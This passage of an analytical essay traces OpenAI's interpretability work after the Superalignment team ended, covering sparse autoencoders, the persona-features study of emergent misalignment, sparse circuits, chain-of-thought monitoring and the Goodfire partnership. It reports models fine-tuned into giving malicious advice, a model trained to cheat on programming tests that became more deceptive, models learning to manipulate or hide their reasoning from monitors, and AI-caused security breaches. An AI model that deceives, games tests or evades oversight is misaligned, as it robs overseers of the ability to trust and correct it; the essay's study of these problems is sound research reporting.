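After the team ended, OpenAI kept paying researchers who were still finishing the paper, and David Farhi supported their work. OpenAI also approved a detailed study of its flagship model. The company's blog post included the researchers' unflattering estimate of how much the autoencoder damaged GPT-4's performance. If OpenAI had wanted only a flattering announcement, it could have led with the much higher score on the older measure, which the paper gives in a footnote.

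Releasing the code gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind a training method that OpenAI considered the best available. The disadvantage to OpenAI was small because none of the companies sold sparse autoencoders, but OpenAI could have published the results without releasing the code.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI, also gave evidence that the research could continue. He said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that some of the remaining Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they were allowed to work on similar projects. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate their freedom, since he thought OpenAI was marginalising people concerned about AGI safety.

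On this view, Leike and OpenAI had disagreed about how to organise and fund safety research, and the June paper was an early product of the arrangement OpenAI preferred. This is reasonable, but OpenAI had paid for most of the paper's research under the old arrangement.

### Publication as a defence of OpenAI's reputation

WIRED was more sceptical in *OpenAI Offers a Peek Inside the Guts of ChatGPT* (2024). Former employees had accused OpenAI that week of taking unnecessary risks, and WIRED wrote that the paper was "apparently aimed at showing" that the company was serious about AI risk.

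Readers had good reason to be suspicious. OpenAI had spent the previous three weeks defending its safety record, and a paper on understanding GPT-4 gave it something more substantial to cite. Its post also left out the breakup and announced further tests, which gave readers the impression that the programme was continuing, when the team behind the paper no longer existed.

Kokotajlo told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. If so, outsiders would see only the safety research that suited the company. The autoencoder paper would have passed such a filter easily, because it concerns a method for understanding models and nothing in its main results suggests that GPT-4 is dangerous.

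However, Kokotajlo's account is not direct evidence about this paper. He had left OpenAI in April and was talking about research on the risks of AGI, not interpretability. Leike, who was in a better position to know, did not complain about restrictions on publishing.

Other outlets focused on the science. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts* explained how autoencoders work and how the results could help people understand how safe AI models are. Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks* reported OpenAI's view that understanding models would lead to better ways to make them safe. This coverage helped OpenAI's image, whether or not the company had planned it.

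### What explains the timing

The open letter probably did not prompt the release. Former and current employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June, and OpenAI would have needed more than two days to prepare the paper, the code and the website. The company could have released them earlier than planned after seeing the letter, but there is no public evidence that it did.

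The paper was also a poor answer to the letter, because studying GPT-4's activations met none of the signatories' demands. They wanted AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, let staff report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI answered the letter separately, telling Android Authority (2024) that it was "proud of our track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems". It repeated this to Goldman in August.

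In the paper's acknowledgments, Gao and colleagues thanked Saunders and two other signatories, Carroll Wainwright and Neel Nanda. This suggests that nobody had rewritten the paper as a rebuttal, but it doesn't rule out a public-relations motive, since few journalists read acknowledgments.

Leike's criticism is a more plausible trigger because it came nearly three weeks before the release. But the research began long before his criticism. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2023), a page on a website that hosts interpretability results, dates an earlier OpenAI autoencoder to December 2023. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers wrote that they had done "very extensive" small-scale tests before launching the largest run. The researchers were still editing the text in late May, so they would probably have released it in early June if they had simply published when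 they finished.

Anthropic had given OpenAI a reason not to wait by announcing the study by Templeton and colleagues as the "first ever detailed look inside" a modern production model. Each further week of delay would have made OpenAI's paper look more like an imitation. Competition would also explain why OpenAI emphasised how well its method scaled. This motive is partly about reputation too, but for the quality of OpenAI's research rather than its attention to safety.

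The unfinished GPT-4 run may be a sign of haste, but the paper doesn't show why the researchers would have been in a hurry. They could have been trying to follow Anthropic, to finish before starting new jobs inside the company, or to meet a date that OpenAI's communications staff had set.

The paper's release days after public criticism is weak evidence that OpenAI timed it as a response. OpenAI faced new criticism almost every week from mid-May to early June, so any release date would have looked like one. Holding the paper back would also have attracted suspicion, because Leike had already said publicly that more of his team's work was coming soon.

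Timing alone cannot establish why OpenAI approved the release, and the company could have had more than one reason. One of the researchers wrote on LessWrong that they hoped the paper would help others push autoencoders further and find their limitations faster. An executive worried about OpenAI's image could have approved the same paper because it made the company look careful.

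## What happened to the researchers and the research afterwards

What the researchers and OpenAI did afterwards is better evidence of the company's intentions for interpretability than the June 2024 paper is, because OpenAI had paid for most of the paper's research before it broke up the Superalignment team. If OpenAI meant to keep supporting the field, most of the researchers should have stayed, published more papers and seen the company use their methods. If most of them left and little work followed, that would suggest the paper was the last product of a closed programme. This evidence is imperfect, because people also leave well-funded jobs, and a company can neglect a field for a year and then return to it.

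### The departures of 2024

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that, by his own estimate, about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. He had quit in April, before most of the departures, and presumably relied on friends who still worked there. In the statement Goldman published, an OpenAI spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI risk was crucial and did not dispute his numbers.

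Goldman named eight people who had left after Sutskever and Leike, including Jeffrey Wu, who had managed the core researchers on the autoencoder paper, and Steven Bills, first author of the 2023 study of neurons. She also named John Schulman, whose team had taken over the Superalignment team's responsibilities in May, so OpenAI lost the new head of this work within about three months.

Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up", though he could not give everyone's reasons. Schulman, by contrast, announced that he was moving to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, and wrote that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not why he was leaving. As a departing cofounder he had reasons to be polite, but he did not have to mention the subject.

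Losing nearly half of a specialist group within months is consistent with OpenAI having closed the programme. But Kokotajlo gave no comparable figure for OpenAI's other research groups, and the company also lost senior people from other areas that year.

### The nine authors

Several researchers who worked on the autoencoder paper contributed to two later OpenAI papers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to explain why some harmful training affects a model's behavior more broadly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues described language models built to be easier to understand.

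| Author of the 2024 paper | Later record |
|---|---|
| Leo Gao | First author of the November 2025 paper, at OpenAI |
| Tom Dupré la Tour | Core contributor to the June 2025 paper, at OpenAI |
| Henk Tillman | Wrote a 2025 paper with Dan Mossing, an OpenAI researcher |
| Gabriel Goh | Discussed the November 2025 paper with its authors |
| Rajan Troll | Discussed the November 2025 paper with its authors |
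| Alec Radford | Left OpenAI in December 2024; discussed the November 2025 paper with its authors |
| Ilya Sutskever | Left in May 2024 and cofounded Safe Superintelligence, another AI company |
| Jan Leike | Left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic |
| Jeffrey Wu | Left by August 2024; discussed the November 2025 paper with its authors |

The researchers thanked Goh and Troll in the November paper, but they also thanked people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the acknowledgments do not show where Goh and Troll worked by then.

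Four people had done nearly all the hands-on work on the autoencoder paper. Gao and Dupré la Tour were still doing interpretability research at OpenAI a year or more later, and Tillman probably was too. Wu had left, and so had Saunders, Sutskever and Leike, who had also managed parts of the work. The programme kept most of its core technical staff, which is a better result than one would expect from Kokotajlo's count, but it lost its managers and the people who had argued for the researchers' compute.

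At least one of OpenAI's critics also seems to have worked there after signing a letter critical of the company. Carroll Wainwright signed the *Right to Warn* letter, and Wang and colleagues later thanked him, among others, for training models for their study. Some of these were versions of o3-mini, which did not exist when he signed the letter, and an outsider probably could not have trained them.

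### Persona features and emergent misalignment

The June 2025 paper is about emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues had reported earlier that year. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang and colleagues found that bad advice has the same effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers. A copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its answers, to train o3-mini to give bad advice.

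To find the cause of the misbehaviour, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They put 44 test questions to the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with 1,000 of the latents that had risen, adding each latent's pattern to the model's activations, and kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour without making more than a tenth of the answers incoherent. Steering the fine-tuned copies in the opposite direction with the same ten latents suppressed their misbehaviour.

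The most powerful of the ten latents responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. They suggested that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its main training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the villainous ones because they are likely to give such advice. In their account, the misbehaviour spreads because these characters are also likely to do other harmful things.

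Changes in this one latent's activity separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. They also gave an earlier warning than the usual tests. The latent became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the models still scored zero for misalignment. It also became more active in a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. That model also scored zero for misalignment but had become more deceptive.

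The researchers acknowledged that this was an easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and could trigger it at will, and the fine-tuning had been brief enough to leave most of the model unchanged. Detecting a problem that nobody has thought of would be much harder.

Researchers at the University of Bonn later found similar features in models from other developers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to four openly available models. By steering single features, they made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found many stories about villains and domination.

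The June 2025 paper is good evidence of continuing support. The effect it explains was discovered months after the Superalignment team ended, so the team cannot have left the paper half finished. Wang and colleagues thank "members of the interpretability, frontier evals, and model safety research teams", so OpenAI still had, or again had, an interpretability team in mid-2025. Jakub Pachocki, by then chief scientist, gave feedback, and Gao was one of six people who helped with technical advice and infrastructure.

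The researchers also called the project a "positive update" on the usefulness of sparse autoencoders, which had helped them make progress faster than simpler methods would have. Their autoencoder had about an eighth as many latents as the one that Gao and his coauthors trained on GPT-4. It was big enough for the project, but its size is not evidence that OpenAI was giving this research more compute than before.

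### Sparse circuits

Gao moved away from autoencoders. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained new language models while forcing most of the weights (the numbers that set the strength of each connection) to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. In an ordinary "dense" model, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so every neuron interacts with many others. Each neuron in a sparse model has few connections, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

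They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tests. In one, the model must choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each test they deleted as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed standard, and called what remained a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

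The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers which kind it is. A later layer finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text, where the model uses it. Deleting the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the test, but deleting everything else did not.

The researchers could also use a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. One model determined whether it was inside a nested list by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Very long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability.

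Gao and his coauthors did not use sparse autoencoders for their main results. They argued that explanations built on an autoencoder's latents may partly reflect abstractions chosen by researchers instead of the model's own mechanisms. But in a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and added "bridges" to translate between their activations. Each bridge works like a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations, and it uses a rule closely related to TopK. By changing one of these activations, the researchers could make the dense model more likely to choose the other kind of quotation mark.

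A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of the same ability, and the researchers doubted that one would ever match the most capable models. They hoped instead to train a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

GPT-3's pretraining took about 3 × 10²³ operations. If a sparse equivalent needed 100 to 1,000 times as many, it would take about 1.5 to 15 times the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. The actual figure should be lower, because developers can now match GPT-3 with far less compute than in 2020 and the researchers saw many ways to make sparse training more efficient. Even so, funding such a model would be a much larger commitment than funding the GPT-4 autoencoder, and a much clearer sign of support than another paper on small models.

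OpenAI released the sparse models and the code, and other researchers have built on them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

Six OpenAI researchers wrote the November 2025 paper, and only Gao had also co-written the 2024 paper. Eighteen months after dissolving the Superalignment team, OpenAI was therefore still paying for basic interpretability research that had no obvious use in a product and might take years to become useful.

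### Monitoring and steering in practice

In its June 2024 blog post, OpenAI hoped that features would soon help it monitor and steer its most capable models. The work on persona features came close, since it used GPT-4o, which millions of people were using at the time. But Wang and colleagues steered copies of the model in experiments and did not describe steering it in ChatGPT. They wrote that autoencoders could help build an "early warning system" for unexpected misbehaviour. Gao's team similarly hoped that, at a later stage of its own work, a sparse model trained only on examples of, say, deception could help show that a larger model was safe.

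By 2026 OpenAI relied mainly on another method, chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki (2026) called this the company's "primary bet" in *An Alien Mind*, an essay dated 6 September. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the content of this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

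Pachocki warned that the method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing out any reasoning. He saw promise in combining the method with monitors that can access a model's internals, and wrote that OpenAI was working on such ideas.

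That is close to what OpenAI hoped for in 2024, but a monitor of this kind can be useful without using sparse autoencoders or explaining what it detects. Pachocki compared the study of mechanisms inside a network to neuroscience, which yields insights about small parts of a system whose overall behaviour "evades a description we can fully understand". He did not mention autoencoders. The omission is better evidence that the chief scientist did not regard features as central than that OpenAI had stopped using them. It is only weak evidence of the latter, because an essay for a general audience need not list every tool a company uses.

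In other ways the essay reads like a return to the Superalignment team's agenda. Pachocki wrote that no AI company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He said OpenAI's first priority was to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. The Superalignment team had proposed an automated alignment researcher three years earlier. The new plan is broader because the automated researcher would also make AI more capable. Pachocki thought progress in alignment had usually been closely connected to general progress.

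He also observed that meaningful progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute. He was writing about deep learning in general, but if the same is true of alignment research, the lack of compute Leike complained about probably slowed his team's progress.

### Other signs of OpenAI's priorities in 2026

Early in 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which is easily confused with the Superalignment team. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist".

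The group did not study the activations of language models, so its end has little bearing on interpretability. But OpenAI had now twice set up a separate team with a broad public purpose and dispersed it within a year and a half. This makes it less likely that the 2024 breakup was only a reaction to Sutskever and Leike leaving.

Leike's complaint about priorities came up again in October 2026, when Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, gave their first interview since their dismissal. Roose and Newton (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* that the two researchers believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. This is one side of a dispute, and it concerns different people and events from those of 2024, but it suggests that the disagreement over priorities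 did not end when Leike left.

Staff numbers have become a poorer measure of support. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in mid-August, and that AI agents were doing much of the troubleshooting that researchers once needed colleagues to help with. People still set the priorities. A small interpretability team with plenty of compute could now do more than a larger team could in 2024, so how OpenAI divides its compute matters even more.

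### The Goodfire talks and agreement

In 2026 OpenAI looked outside the company for help with interpretability. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's staff "scrambled" that summer to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. During this time Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, whose technology is meant to explain why AI models behave as they do. The possible price was more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in another role, according to a summary of the report by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger known as thezvi.)

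OpenAI and Goodfire agreed to work together. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would examine the company's models and safeguards from within.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said that Goodfire's interpretability researchers would monitor and debug training runs and work on alignment. They would report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who would use the findings to make models safer, but Goodfire would also publish some of what it learned. Apollo, by contrast, will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company.

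Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part looked like "contract work for OpenAI", though he was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. He and NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) pointed out that the programme as a whole fell short of the "employee level" access that Altman had promised to outside evaluators. The shortfall matters most for organisations meant to judge OpenAI independently. Goodfire's researchers could be useful to OpenAI without much independence, as long as they can inspect the models.

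The episode could be a sign of renewed commitment. The reported price is about what OpenAI spent on all its research compute in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and at least 50 times the value of a 1–2% share of that compute. Altman took part in the talks himself. After they failed, OpenAI still brought in Goodfire's researchers to work on its training runs, which is closer to practical use than the 2025 experiments were.

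The commitment was probably smaller than the price suggests, though. OpenAI was much richer in 2026 than in 2024, and buyers often pay for startups with their own shares. OpenAI would also have acquired a business with its own staff and technology, which it might have wanted as much for debugging products as for safety.

It is also possible that OpenAI went to Goodfire because its own interpretability researchers could not do what it needed. The talks took place while staff were struggling to explain the breaches, which fits this explanation. Some of the expertise Goodfire offered came from Cammarata, a former OpenAI employee whose work particularly interested Altman. If OpenAI had kept more of its interpretability researchers and given them more compute, it might have had less need for outside help.

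But a shortage in 2026 would not prove that OpenAI had neglected the field since 2024. The breaches would have strained any interpretability team, and a company can reasonably want tools that its own staff have not built. Anthropic, for example, has invested in Goodfire even though it has one of the largest interpretability teams in the industry. OpenAI most likely wanted more interpretability research than it had, whether or not it had neglected the field.

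It is unclear whether the autoencoder paper led to the agreement. OpenAI did not specify in its description which methods Goodfire will use, and Cammarata doubts the main reason for using sparse autoencoders.

### Effects of 2024 and effects of later events

The interpretability researchers lost their separate leaders and their own claim to compute when the Superalignment team broke up. It is less clear whether the breakup led to the later resignations, because Goldman did not report why Wu and Bills left, and Schulman denied that he left over a lack of support.

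On 25 September 2024, according to Platformer, Murati announced that she was leaving, along with two senior researchers. According to Kahn, she and one of those researchers, Bob McGrew, had both dealt with the Superalignment team's requests for extra compute. The 2025 papers therefore depended largely on decisions by other people, including Pachocki and Mark Chen. They are evidence that OpenAI supported interpretability under its new research leaders, but not that Murati and McGrew had treated the Superalignment team fairly.

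OpenAI's preference for chain-of-thought monitoring began before the breakup. Pachocki dates the first convincing results on reasoning models to mid-2023, about when the company announced the Superalignment team, and writes that OpenAI understood the potential of reading the models' reasoning while it was developing them. Even if the team had survived, OpenAI would have had a cheaper and simpler alternative to features. Chain-of-thought monitoring lost some of its advantage in 2026, when models' written reasoning became less revealing and OpenAI had security breaches to explain. Those problems did more to renew OpenAI's interest in the internals of its models than anything it decided in May or June 2024.
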